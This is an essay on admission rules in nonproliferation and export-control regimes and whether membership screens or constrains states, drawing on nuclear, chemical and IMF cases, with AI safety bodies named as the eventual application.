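# Open or conditional membership in nonproliferation regimes: effects on compliance and lessons for AI

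## What it means to be inside or outside a control regime

A control regime is a treaty, organisation or informal arrangement through which states limit the spread or use of a dangerous technology. The main regimes cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, conventional arms, and the materials and machines used to make them. Much of this equipment also has civilian uses (a fermenter can grow a vaccine culture or a pathogen), so governments rarely ban it outright and instead agree on who may buy what and under which conditions. They first have to decide which states can belong to the agreement, and the founders of different regimes have done this in very different ways. The founders of bodies for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) now face the same decision.

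### Treaties that any state may join

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, has two classes of member. States that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states and may keep their arsenals. These are the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China, and no other state can now qualify. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards, which are the accounting, monitoring and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons.

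Any state may join the NPT without the approval of existing members. Inspection comes after entry, and a new member has eighteen months from the start of its talks with the IAEA to bring a safeguards agreement into force. If inspectors later find a breach, the agency's 35-state board can refer it to the UN Security Council. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) point out in *Governing dual-use technologies*, a comparison of five security agreements, that the IAEA itself cannot punish anyone.

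Nearly every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, counted three states that had never signed (Israel, India and Pakistan) and one, North Korea, that signed and then renounced the treaty. On Verdier's account, states with little to give up, such as Mexico, Senegal and Morocco, signed for what the treaty itself offered them, chiefly access to nuclear fuel. South Korea also needed pressure and inducements from the United States. When it planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, the United States blocked the purchase by threatening to cut off supplies for a reactor under construction and promising to keep its forces in South Korea.

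The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons. It too is open to every state without a vote, and 193 have joined. A state may join while it still holds a stockpile, but must then destroy the weapons under the supervision of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, is just as open but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union belonged to it and ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed the work, as Wasil and colleagues recount. Syria used chemical weapons while a member of the CWC. The other members could not prevent this, but they suspended some of Syria's rights under the convention.

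### Supplier groups, where the members decide

A supplier group is an informal group of exporting states that agree on which sensitive goods to control. None of the four main groups rests on a treaty, and all four decide by consensus. Any member can therefore block a candidate from joining, and a state that joins gains a veto over the group's later decisions. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia has used its veto to block updates to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, one of the four.

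The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) formed after India's 1974 nuclear test and has 48 members. The NSG's *Participants* page sets out the factors members weigh when considering a candidate for membership, including whether the candidate can supply the listed goods (including goods in transit), follows the group's guidelines, has an export control law in force, and fully complies with the NPT or an equivalent treaty.

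The G7 countries founded the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) in 1987 to restrain exports of missiles and drones, especially those able to carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. It now has 35 members. Its entry standard has the loosest wording of the four regimes. According to the MTCR's *Membership* page, members "tend to consider" whether a candidate would strengthen non-proliferation, has shown a lasting commitment to it, and enforces effective export controls.

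The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996 with 33 states and has grown to 42. It covers conventional arms and more than a thousand dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a chapter that the group's own secretariat wrote for the World Trade Organization, describes it as open worldwide to any state that meets the criteria. The criteria concern what the state produces or exports, whether its national controls draw on the group's lists, its record on non-proliferation treaties, and how well its export controls work.

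The Australia Group covers chemicals, biological agents and the equipment for handling them. The group has 43 participants by the WTO's count (42 countries and the European Union). It has the firmest entry rule. According to its *Membership* page, a candidate must meet every criterion, with no exemptions, before the members vote. The criteria include good standing in both the CWC and the BWC, working licensing and enforcement, and legal penalties that the government is willing to apply.

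### What a candidate has to show

Open admission allows any state or firm that accepts the obligations to join, whatever its past conduct. The CWC is the clearest example because a government can join while it still holds the banned weapons. Conditional admission requires a candidate to show first that it already meets a standard of conduct, as in the Australia Group. A government that wants to join the group knows which laws to pass and which treaties to keep, and each step brings it closer to membership.

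An identity test can look similar from outside because it also keeps states waiting. But it judges candidates by what they are (their alliances, nationality or political system), so no change of conduct can by itself satisfy it. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to withhold strategic goods from the Soviet bloc. CoCom had 17 members in 1993, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Wassenaar Arrangement*. Better export control laws would not have brought Moscow closer to membership, because the Soviet bloc was CoCom's target. After the members replaced CoCom with the Wassenaar Arrangement, Russia joined as a founding member.

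Only a test of conduct gives a government outside the regime a reason to reform in order to get in. Reform can't help it pass an identity test, and under open admission it can join just by making a promise. Defenders of open admission base their case on what happens after a state joins.

Actual entry rules don't fit these definitions neatly. A state that neither makes nor ships the relevant goods fails one of the NSG's membership factors however well it behaves. Because admission requires consensus, a candidate can also satisfy every published criterion and still be blocked by a member that objects to its alliances or wants something in return. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a member doubts the candidate's conduct or is blocking it for political reasons. China's application to the MTCR and India's to the NSG both ran into this problem. The more discretion members keep, the less a candidate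 can count on reform to get it in.

### Members, adherents, observers and outsiders

A state that is not a member of a control regime can still be an adherent, which means it applies the regime's rules but has no vote. Under the procedure that the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) describes, a government becomes an adherent by writing to the head of the IAEA, committing itself to the guidelines, and asking for the letter to be published. No existing member has to agree. The Missile Technology Control Regime lists four adherents: Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia. All four are full members of the NSG, so a state can be a member of one regime and only an adherent to another.

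An observer attends meetings without taking part in decisions. The NSG has two permanent observers, the European Commission and the chair of the Zangger Committee, an older body of nuclear exporters. The MTCR and the Wassenaar Arrangement have no observer category. NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group* describes a halfway position that the NSG created in 1993. The NSG could let a country attend meetings if it had accepted the guidelines on specifically nuclear goods but not yet those on dual-use goods. The country had to accept both sets before it could participate fully.

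An MTCR adherent has no vote and no access to the members' confidential exchange of information. Members, like adherents, have no entitlement to another member's technology, as the MTCR stresses. Neither group is inspected under the regime, which has no arrangements for verifying compliance.

Outsiders have none of these positions, but since 2004 UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every state to maintain export controls. The European Leadership Network, a security policy organisation, says that many states outside the NSG could still export items useful to a weapons programme, and that each new member makes consensus harder to reach. Adherence can avoid that problem by extending the rules to more exporters without giving them vetoes, but it also gives them no say in rules they have promised to follow.

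### Joining, complying and making a difference

Participation means having joined a control regime, and compliance means keeping its rules. A regime is effective if the technology spreads less than it would have without the regime. Participation and compliance are each weak evidence of effectiveness, though people often infer it from them.

Governments choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. They may therefore comply with little enforcement because the treaty requires little change from them. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) makes the classic version of this argument, in reply to scholars who had found that states mostly keep their treaties with little enforcement and had concluded that enforcement matters little. It compares their reasoning to that of a school board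 member who counts wrong notes at orchestra concerts and finds no more of them in a district that has cut rehearsals by three quarters. She decides that rehearsals are useless, although the orchestra may have switched to easier music.

An agreement's depth is how far it makes its members behave differently from how they would without it. One of the article's examples of a shallow treaty is the 1972 US-Soviet Interim Agreement from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). It froze the number of launchers for intercontinental missiles at the existing level, but the United States was building no new ones and the Soviet Union could finish those it had begun. Both could add submarine-launched missiles, and the agreement did little to stop either from improving the weapons it had. Both governments could therefore comply fully and still arm much as they had planned.

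Members have a stronger temptation to cheat on deeper agreements. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a model of two states that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. The states promise each other cuts, and if one cheats, the other returns to high tariffs for a set number of periods. A promised cut of 5 percent holds if cheating brings two periods of punishment. As the promised cut grows, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Even permanent punishment supports a cut of only about 37 percent. These figures depend on the model's assumptions and don't describe a real treaty, but the mechanism applies to admission. Admitting an unwilling member is riskier for a regime with demanding rules and weak penalties than for one whose rules require little.

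Depth also varies between members of the same treaty. Raustiala (2000), in *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*, observes that the NPT requires many states only to continue what they already do. That seems true of Senegal but not of South Korea, which gave up a plutonium plant under American pressure. A count of compliant members treats the two the same, although the regime changed much more in South Korea.

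A law can also improve behavior without achieving full compliance. Raustiala cites Los Angeles, which broke the federal limits on ozone pollution on as many as 180 days a year in the late 1980s, but on an estimated fewer than 60 days in 1999. The city was still in breach, but its air was much cleaner, at least partly because of the law. By the same logic, a state that enters a regime with a poor record and partly reforms may contribute more than one that had nothing to change. The analogy doesn't show whether such states do reform after entry.

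Wide participation, like high compliance, does not prove that a regime works. The MTCR grew from seven members to 35, yet the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) found that missiles and the technology behind them had spread over the same 35 years. The regime may still have slowed that spread, but we cannot observe what would have happened without it. *Durable institution under fire?*, an article on the future of the NPT, counts widespread membership among the reasons for that treaty's success, because it strengthens the nonproliferation norm and makes illicit transfers easier to detect. The article also warns that wide membership without enforcement can undermine a regime, citing known human rights abusers that join human rights treaties.

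### How the rules reach firms

Governments are the members of the treaties and supplier groups, but companies make and sell most of the goods on the control lists, so governments usually apply the controls to companies through national licensing law. A supplier group agrees on a list, and each member writes it into its own regulations. An exporter must then apply for a licence, and officials consider the destination, the security situation there, the sensitivity of the item, the buyer and the stated use. Many governments also have "catch-all" rules, which require a licence for unlisted goods if the buyer may want them for a weapon.

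Each member government, rather than the group, approves or refuses exports. Members tell one another about refusals so that a buyer turned away in one country cannot quietly try the next. In the NSG and the MTCR, a member is supposed to consult the government that refused a sale before approving the same sale itself. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, a refusal by one member does not oblige the others to refuse. These arrangements depend on each member having a working licensing office. If a state joins without one, its exporters are in practice still outside the regime, which is why all four groups ask about export controls before they admit a new member.

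The other route is for firms to join a body of their own. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Such a body deals directly with the people who run the equipment and doesn't have to wait for legislation. However, it binds only its members, and like states, they must choose whether to admit a careless operator and help it improve or keep it out until it has improved.

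Supporters of open admission argue that a state or firm should be admitted early, because membership creates officials, laws and interests that later keep it compliant. Supporters of conditional admission argue that the candidate should show compliance first, because a member admitted too soon weakens the rules and has already received the reward that might have persuaded it to reform.

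## The argument that membership creates defenders of compliance at home

Supporters of open admission expect a new member's own officials to help keep it compliant. Their argument has four premises:

1. Joining obliges a state to set up offices, pass laws and keep records.
2. The people who run them acquire budgets, careers and allies, and with these a stake in the state's compliance.
3. Those people have influence when a leader considers a breach.
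4. They would not have existed, or would have been much weaker, if the state had stayed outside.

The argument fails if any one of these is false. Officials don't constrain a leader who can ignore them, and officials who would have been there anyway are no reason to admit a state. Political scientists use the term "domestic constituency" for officials, firms, scientists or voters who gain from their country's compliance and can penalise its leaders for a breach. If joining created the constituency, the regime is constraining its members, meaning that joining leads them to comply when they otherwise would not. The rival explanation is screening, in which the states that join are the ones already willing to comply. Duck of Minerva (2013), an academic blog on world politics, describes mobilising domestic groups as one of the prominent ways in which institutions might constrain states they have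 no power to punish.

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan 1996) applied this idea to the NPT. Most scholars and officials then assumed that states build the bomb when they face a serious military threat. Sagan added two other explanations, one based on norms and one based on domestic politics. In the domestic politics model, a weapons programme serves the interests of particular people: the staff of the nuclear energy establishment, parts of the military, and politicians whose party or voters favour the bomb. The treaty can strengthen their opponents. Its negotiations and review conferences give some officials in the foreign and defence ministries a personal and bureaucratic interest in preserving it. IAEA monitoring discourages a country's own nuclear organisations from unregulated work, and the campaign groups formed around the treaty support like-minded groups in each country.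 Sagan presents this as an implication of the model and doesn't test it. He also concedes that nobody has a developed theory of when such coalitions form and when they win.

### Offices, laws and records

Control treaties require their members to create some laws or institutions at home. A non-nuclear member of the NPT must keep a national system of accounts for its nuclear material, so somebody has to measure the material, send reports to the IAEA and accompany the inspectors. Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must designate a national authority and make the banned activities crimes under its own law. The Biological Weapons Convention requires much less, since members must prohibit biological weapons at home but need not name an office to deal with the treaty.

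A government can accept a duty of this kind and then do little about it. Resolution 1540 requires states to pass laws against the spread of weapons of mass destruction to terrorists and other non-state groups. It is useful for studying how much governments do because it binds even states that never agreed to it, whereas a treaty binds only states that chose to join and may already have been willing to comply.

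In *Keeping Up with the Neighbors*, a research paper for the US Air War College, Conroy (2016) distinguishes between reporting, passing laws and enforcing them. Resolution 1540 asks governments to do all three, but a government can do any of these without the others. Conroy asked whether states with a strong rule of law do more. He took his scores from a Nuclear Threat Initiative index that rates 176 countries on nuclear security and includes implementation of Resolution 1540 as one of its 19 indicators. He measured the rule of law by the share of a country's money that people keep in savings deposits and similar accounts instead of cash, reasoning that people tie up their money only where they trust the courts to enforce contracts.

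Countries with a stronger rule of law scored higher on the index as a whole, but not on Resolution 1540. A year later, Conroy (2017), in *Nonproliferation Regime Compliance*, found that the rule of law was strongly related to both scores. This doctoral dissertation took its main measure of the rule of law from the World Governance Indicators, which rate how well countries are run, so the finding on Resolution 1540 may depend on how the rule of law is measured. A country's region had a strong influence in both studies. Argentina and South Africa were predicted to score low to middling but scored well above their regions, and Malaysia was predicted to score high but scored low.

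The same legal duty produces far more administrative machinery in some countries than in others. The scores also count laws and reports, which are easier to observe than the standing of the officials behind them. This evidence is consistent with the premise that joining creates offices, but only in states whose governments have the means and some inclination to carry out the duty.

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, helps pay for compliance staff in developing countries. In 1990 its members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, through which richer members pay the compliance costs of developing countries. Only members can receive the money, which covers new factory equipment and what the fund calls institutional strengthening, chiefly the staff and running costs of a national ozone office. The office collects figures on the chemicals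 its country makes and imports, reports them to the protocol's secretariat, helps run import licensing and coordinates the conversion of factories. Its staff meet their counterparts from nearby countries in regional networks run by the UN Environment Programme.

Under the Montreal Protocol, outsiders deliberately built national ozone offices, funded them and introduced them to allies. Developing and rich countries alike have since stopped almost all production and use of the chemicals that the protocol first targeted. The offices don't explain all of that decline, since the protocol's fund also paid for factory conversions, members restricted trade with nonmembers, and manufacturers found substitutes. The case is good evidence that a regime can deliberately create such offices, but much weaker evidence that their officials could hold back a leader who wanted a weapon, because no head of government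 thought that national survival depended on refrigerants.

### How officials acquire a stake

An official whose job is to report to the IAEA has a reason to want the reporting to continue. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, a review of research on why states gave up the bomb, summarises the political scientist Maria Rost Rublee's broader view of Japan and Egypt. In her view, the NPT changed how elites valued nuclear weapons, and the commitments made under it "grew legs" as bureaucracies and budgets formed around them. Potter calls this plausible but notes that other scholars interpret the same countries differently.

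The best-documented case of nuclear officials acquiring interests and pressing them on a government comes from India, where the officials wanted a bomb. India never joined the NPT. Sagan recounts that after China's first nuclear test in 1964, Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri argued against an Indian arsenal, partly because he thought the estimated cost of $42 million to $84 million was too high. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's Atomic Energy Commission, lobbied loudly for one. He claimed that fifty bombs would cost less than $21 million, but he left out the cost of the reactors and plutonium separation plants. Shastri compromised by approving secret work that would let India set off a "peaceful" nuclear explosion within six months of a decision. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, opposed the idea and ordered the preparations to stop.

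Sarabhai died in 1971. The scientists who wanted a test then lobbied Prime Minister Indira Gandhi and formed an alliance with the defence laboratories, whose help they needed to make the explosive parts. India tested its device in May 1974. The defence minister reportedly heard about the final decision ten days before the explosion and the foreign minister 48 hours before, and nobody consulted the armed forces about how they might use such a weapon. Sagan acknowledges that Gandhi never explained why she approved the test. Still, the history suggests that budgets and careers turn officials into advocates, and that the views of one agency head can matter a good deal. It also shows that it matters where officials work, since arms control staff are usually in the foreign ministry, which in India reportedly had only two days' notice of the test.

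NPT membership can also build up a nuclear establishment, because the treaty promotes civilian reactors in exchange for safeguards. When Sagan wrote, 57 states were running or building power or research reactors, and by one estimate about thirty had the industry and expertise to make a weapon in a crash programme. A state that joins may therefore acquire treaty officials in one ministry and a large, usually better-funded nuclear agency in another.

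Defenders of open admission can answer that a civilian nuclear agency has much to lose from a breach if it depends on foreign fuel and equipment. Kazakhstan, which inherited Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991, offers some support for this. Potter reports that its leaders were receptive to the American argument that the future of their nuclear energy programme depended on giving the weapons up. Sagan suggests funding other research so that scientists don't need a weapons programme for their income and prestige. Statistical studies have tried to estimate whether the treaty on balance strengthens the bomb's opponents or its supporters.

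### When a leader considers a breach

Domestic groups with a stake in an agreement may lack the influence to hold their government to it. In *Why Comply?* (2005), the political scientist Xinyuan Dai uses a game-theoretic model to work out when they can. In the model, a government's decision to comply depends on how many votes the affected groups command and how well they can monitor what the government is doing.

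In a simplified model, let B be what a leader gains from a breach, p the chance that the constituency finds out, and C the political penalty it can then impose. The leader has reason to comply only if p × C is greater than B. Suppose the constituency could impose a penalty ten times as large as the gain, but has only a one in twenty chance of finding out. The expected penalty is then half the gain, so the leader still gains by cheating. A treaty office that strengthens the constituency therefore makes little difference if the office can't find out what happens in the laboratories.

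Some voters also stand to lose from compliance. *The Conditional Nature of Democratic Compliance* (Dai 2006) drops the assumption that the whole electorate benefits and models competing groups, which makes the effect of democracy on compliance conditional. Stephen Chaudoin, whose working paper Duck of Minerva discusses, also draws attention to the people who stand to lose. An institution that mobilises supporters of compliance may therefore mobilise opponents as well.

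Nuclear treaties are weak on both counts. Exporters lose money and complain when a government breaks a trade agreement, and victims may be able to go to court when it breaks a human rights treaty. The nuclear regime has few such links to domestic law and gives few firms or voters a reason to organise, and governments nearly always keep weapons work secret. This is a serious objection to the claim that treaty officials have influence at the decisive moment. The best reply is that Sagan's mechanism needs only a few well-placed people who can delay a decision, supply a minister with arguments or warn a foreign ally. Even that reply depends on how other members behave, as Sagan notes, because supporters of the bomb can win the argument at home by pointing to the nuclear powers' reliance on their arsenals.

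In Australia, such people won. The country is now a leading supporter of nonproliferation, but declassified documents show that parts of its government tried repeatedly to obtain nuclear weapons, and in 1958 Australian officials approached the British about them. Walsh (2001), in *Bombs Unbuilt*, was reacting against the field's habit of studying only the states that built the bomb and ignoring some thirty that considered it and held back. He used archives and interviews from Australia and Egypt to compile 132 nuclear decisions and outcomes, then tested fifteen hypotheses against these and other evidence. Explanations based on organisational politics and international regimes did much better than those based on threats, money and technology, or anti-nuclear norms, which failed to account for the outcomes.

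*From Ambivalence to Influence*, a study of Australia's part in the NPT negotiations, describes the dispute that decided Australia's position on the treaty. Australia had made nuclear policy case by case, but it needed a single position once the United States made clear that it expected its ally to sign. Members of John Gorton's government and of the nuclear science bureaucracy, who wanted to adopt nuclear technology for both civil and military use, fought the treaty's supporters and lost. Australia also demanded and received concessions, including an account of how the United States interpreted the treaty. It signed in 1970 and ratified in 1973.

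The argument for open admission predicts this kind of contest, and Walsh's results suggest that such contests shape outcomes. His 132 decisions come from only two countries, though, and both ended up without the bomb. There are also rival accounts of the Australian case, which Hymans (2023) calls "almost totally untheorized" before proposing his own theory. A bigger problem is that Australia's dispute took place before it joined, so the treaty's supporters can't have owed their positions to membership. The treaty forced the government to choose, which gave opponents of the bomb something to rally behind. An open offer of membership can have that effect, but a conditional offer might too.

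South Africa is another reason to doubt that officials have much power. By 1989 it had six nuclear devices after nearly twenty years of work. F. W. de Klerk became president that September and immediately asked for a report on dismantling them. The government destroyed the devices and joined the NPT in 1991. Sagan thinks that fear of who would inherit the weapons after white rule ended strongly influenced the decision. If a president could overrule a nuclear establishment that had already built the bomb, another president could presumably overrule a treaty office. He would not have to cheat, since the NPT lets a member withdraw on three months' notice, a clause that North Korea has invoked.

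### Iraq and the Soviet biological programme

Iraq ratified the NPT in 1969 and accepted IAEA inspections. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a well-developed nuclear weapons programme, and some of the sensitive work had been going on next to buildings they had been visiting. Scientists from the Iraqi Atomic Energy Commission, the body that dealt with the IAEA, had done much of the weapons work. Iraq had the offices and records that membership is supposed to create, but the careers of the people in those offices depended on helping the leader break the treaty. Solingen (1994), in *The Political Economy of Nuclear Restraint*, uses Iraq's ratification as her example of a formal commitment that was not effective.

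At least one Iraqi scientist did object. Hussain al-Shahristani, a senior figure at the commission, refused by his own account to work on a bomb, and he spent more than ten years in prison. In terms of the simplified model, he knew about the project but had no way to penalize Saddam Hussein for it. A supporter of open admission can fairly say that the argument was never meant for a dictatorship that imprisons dissenters. That limits the argument to countries with independent officials and some public debate, which may not be the countries whose promises worry the other members most.

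The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of the three governments that held the treaty's official documents. Soon afterwards it created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical and biotechnology organisation that secretly researched and developed biological weapons. Biopreparat grew into a large network of institutes, whose budgets and careers gave people an interest in continuing the breach, much as the argument for open admission expects a treaty office to give people an interest in compliance. Soviet diplomats who defended the convention abroad had no control over the laboratories. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the institutes, exposed the work only by defecting to Britain in 1989.

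The Soviet case damages the argument less than the Iraqi one does, because the Biological Weapons Convention did little to create defenders. It required no national office and sent no inspectors for a worried official to talk to. In Iraq, the nonproliferation regime had both a national office to deal with and inspectors in the country, yet it still missed the programme. IAEA members responded by giving inspectors wider access in countries that agree to it, which raises the chance of discovery (p in the model) without relying on local officials.

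### Whether the defenders would exist without membership

Solingen's explanation of nuclear restraint gives treaty offices little role. She observed that the threats facing states such as South Korea, Israel and Taiwan had stayed much the same for thirty years, while some of these states had changed their nuclear policies. She attributed these changes to the coalition in power. Governments that want to open their economies depend on banks, exporters and finance officials, who need access to foreign markets and resent spending on unproductive defence and energy projects. Such governments are more likely to accept nuclear restraint than nationalist or radical religious ones. In Argentina and Brazil, civilian governments backed by supporters of economic liberalisation dropped nuclear programmes that soldiers and atomic energy officials had run with little outside control.

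On this account, the coalition leads the country both to join the treaty and to forgo nuclear weapons. The country would have behaved much the same without a treaty office, which looks effective because it opens at about the same time. Solingen's later research on nine states, which Potter reviews, found that most of them, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, had chosen to remain non-nuclear before they ratified the NPT. Potter also cites Jacques Hymans's argument that if the treaty mattered so much, far more states should have built the bomb before it became widely accepted. Hymans thinks few leaders have ever wanted nuclear weapons.

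Potter replies that these critics base their conclusions on a small number of countries, and he questions whether those countries are the right ones for testing the treaty's effect. He would want a larger set from the years after the NPT came into force. Supporters of open admission can also argue that officials preserve the decision to give up the bomb after the coalition that made it has lost power, without claiming that officials caused the original decision. Solingen's own approach leaves some room for this argument, since she also examines how international institutions affect the stability of domestic coalitions.

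When nationalists replace a liberalising government in a member state, restraint should weaken if Solingen is right. If the constituency argument is right, restraint should outlast the liberalising coalition, and there should be records of officials resisting a change of course. A study that followed enough members through such changes of government would do more to settle which account is right than further work on why states signed.

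Potter's own research covers Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which inherited Soviet nuclear weapons on independence and had no time to build treaty offices before deciding to give them up in the 1990s. He found that the NPT was only a secondary factor in their decisions. Ukraine's leaders feared economic collapse and the loss of Crimea, neither of which a nuclear arsenal would have prevented, and they knew that their access to foreign capital depended on their nuclear policy. The leader of Belarus, Stanislav Shushkevich, was a nuclear physicist who thought the weapons were immoral and unnecessary. Potter nevertheless agrees with Lawrence Scheinman, who judged in the 1990s that the treaty was necessary for nonproliferation but not sufficient. Scheinman conceded that nearly every national decision had some explanation other than the NPT, but held that the treaty changed the setting in which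 governments decided.

Resolution 1540 also weakens the fourth premise. It binds states outside the NPT as well, so a state can acquire some of this machinery without joining a treaty. Conditional admission can produce it too, since a candidate for the Australia Group has to hire its licensing officials before the members vote. Supporters of open admission need to show that membership creates defenders in states that would not, or could not, have created them to gain entry. The ozone offices are their best example, because many of the governments were poor and only members received money to pay the staff. But a state rich enough to export missile parts or reactor components can usually afford a licensing office before it joins.

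## Do members comply because they joined?

Few members of the NPT have tried to build nuclear weapons. In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Institutions*, Kaplow counts sixteen states, excluding the five that the treaty allows to keep their arsenals, that had an active weapons programme at some point between 1968 and 2010. Nine of the sixteen belonged to the treaty during at least part of their programme. The NPT had more than 180 members by 2010, so roughly 95 percent of them never had a programme while they were members.

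Both screening and constraining could produce a rate that high. Suppose that 100 states join a treaty and 95 comply. If 94 of those 95 never wanted the weapon, the treaty changed the behaviour of one state, but if 30 would have built it outside the treaty, it changed the behaviour of 30. The compliance rate is 95 percent in both cases because it doesn't measure what members would have done if they had not joined.

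Comparing members with non-members does not reliably show whether a treaty improves compliance, because governments choose whether to join. Researchers call this the selection problem. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, von Stein (2005) compares it to testing a new drug by letting people decide for themselves whether to take it. The sick would take it and the healthy would not, so the drug could look harmful even if it worked. With treaties the error probably runs the other way, because governments that already intend to comply are more likely to sign. A simple comparison then makes the treaty look more effective than it is.

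### Three kinds of joiner

*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes three kinds of government that might belong to the treaty. The first never wanted nuclear weapons and joins gladly, because it gains access to civilian nuclear technology and gives up nothing it had planned. The second planned to pursue them but joins reluctantly, because its allies press it and it fears becoming an outcast. Once it has joined, inspections and the threat of sanctions or force make a weapons programme too risky. The third wants nuclear weapons and regrets that an earlier government ratified the treaty, but expelling the inspectors would reveal its plans.

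These governments all look the same in a dataset, as members without a weapons programme. Asking them would not reliably tell them apart, because a government that wants the bomb has good reason to deny ever wanting it. The scheme also leaves out governments that join and cheat anyway, as Iraq did.

Whether a regime should have open admission depends partly on which kinds of governments join. Admitting governments that never wanted the weapon puts little burden on the regime but also has little effect. Open admission restrains only governments that joined reluctantly and later governments that want the weapon but are bound by a predecessor's commitment. Its defenders therefore need evidence that such governments are common.

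Political scientists can't assign treaty membership at random, which would settle whether it causes compliance, so they have tried to correct for selection statistically. Their most instructive dispute concerns currency controls, where there are far more cases than in nuclear weapons.

### The dispute over the IMF's Article VIII

Members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) may accept Article VIII of its founding treaty. A government that does so promises not to restrict the payments its residents make and receive in ordinary foreign trade. It can't formally take the promise back, and the IMF offers no direct reward for making it.

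Von Stein's data cover up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Signatories imposed restrictions in 26 percent of the yearly observations, and non-signatories in 76 percent. Some of that 50-point gap reflects economic circumstances. Beth Simmons, who published the original study in 2000, controlled for several of these and still found that signing made a government up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. She argued that a government that signs puts its reputation with the markets at risk and will suffer if it breaks its word.

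Von Stein found that the share of governments imposing restrictions fell from 70 percent to 31 percent over roughly the last four years before they signed. After controlling for economic conditions, she could not distinguish governments in those years from those that had already signed. The IMF's practice helps explain this, because its officials encouraged a country to remove its restrictions and usually urged it to sign only after it had done so. Formally, any member could sign, but in practice Article VIII worked much like conditional admission.

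Her correction treats signing and restricting as two linked decisions. In simplified form:

- tendency to sign = measured factors + u
- tendency to restrict = measured factors + e

Here u and e stand for unmeasured influences on signing and on restricting, such as how strongly a country's leaders believe in open markets. If u and e are unrelated, an ordinary comparison of signatories with non-signatories gives the treaty's effect correctly. If governments with a high u tend to have a low e, the comparison wrongly attributes the effect of leaders' beliefs to the treaty. Von Stein estimated the correlation between u and e at −0.53 among signatories, which is strong evidence of selection. Among non-signatories it was −0.34, but that estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. After she corrected for selection, signing made a government 13 percentage points less likely to restrict in the first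 year after it had lifted its controls, and made almost no difference later. She concluded that Article VIII mostly screens governments, because the work of qualifying deters those that do not intend to comply.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied to this cut from 27 points to 13. They accept that treaties screen their members, but argue that this is not evidence against treaties also constraining them. A government may sign in good faith and later face an unforeseen crisis that makes restrictions tempting. Because it has staked its reputation, it will try harder to avoid them than a government that never signed. On this view, a treaty can change its members' behavior even if only willing governments join.

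They also dispute how to interpret the four years before signature. If a government removes its restrictions so that it can sign credibly, the treaty caused the reform even though the reform came first. Von Stein had considered this and thought it unlikely, partly because restrictions became more common again after the year of signature, which would be odd if governments were worried about their reputations. The dispute matters for admission rules because supporters of conditional admission hope that governments will reform in order to get in, and a study that measures only what happens after entry will miss those reforms.

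In their reply, Simmons and Hopkins ran von Stein's model without its selection correction. For countries that had last imposed restrictions one year earlier, the effect of signing was 16 points without the correction and 13 with it. Most of the fall from 27 points to 13 therefore came from her other choices, especially how she accounted for the time since a country last imposed restrictions. Simmons and Hopkins also found that one of her variables, which marks the years after signature, predicts almost perfectly whether a country has signed, so the model has no reliable solution.

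Their own estimate uses matching, pairing each signatory with a non-signatory that resembled it beforehand. They started with 66 countries that signed and 1,634 six-year periods in which a country did not. Most of those periods were too unlike the signatories' to be useful for comparison, since the average estimated chance of signing was 43 percent in the signing group and 2 percent in the other. Matching on earlier restrictions and the estimated chance of signing, they found good partners for 42 to 47 of the signatories. They accounted for political will through things that might reflect it, such as openness to foreign capital and membership of the world trade system. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than their partners. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the effect could be slight or very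 large.

About two thirds of the matched signatories still had restrictions the year before they signed. This slightly favours open admission, because the estimate comes largely from countries that had not reformed well in advance. But the IMF generally refused to let a country accept Article VIII while its restrictions were in place. Part of the improvement may come from this entry requirement, and matching can't separate its effect from that of the promise.

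Simmons and Hopkins used von Stein's model to compare the effect of signing on different states, and found an effect of 14 points for a typical signatory and 10 for a typical non-signatory. These estimates overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Still, a regime considering a candidate needs the figure for non-signatories, because the average effect on existing members may overstate the effect of joining on the candidate.

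### An estimate for nuclear weapons

Unlike breaches of Article VIII, which are frequent and fairly easy to observe, nuclear weapons programmes are rare and secret. Early statistical work on the NPT was inconclusive. *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) reviewed thirteen earlier quantitative studies. Six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Most such studies provided little evidence about causation because they had no good way to account for governments' reasons for joining.

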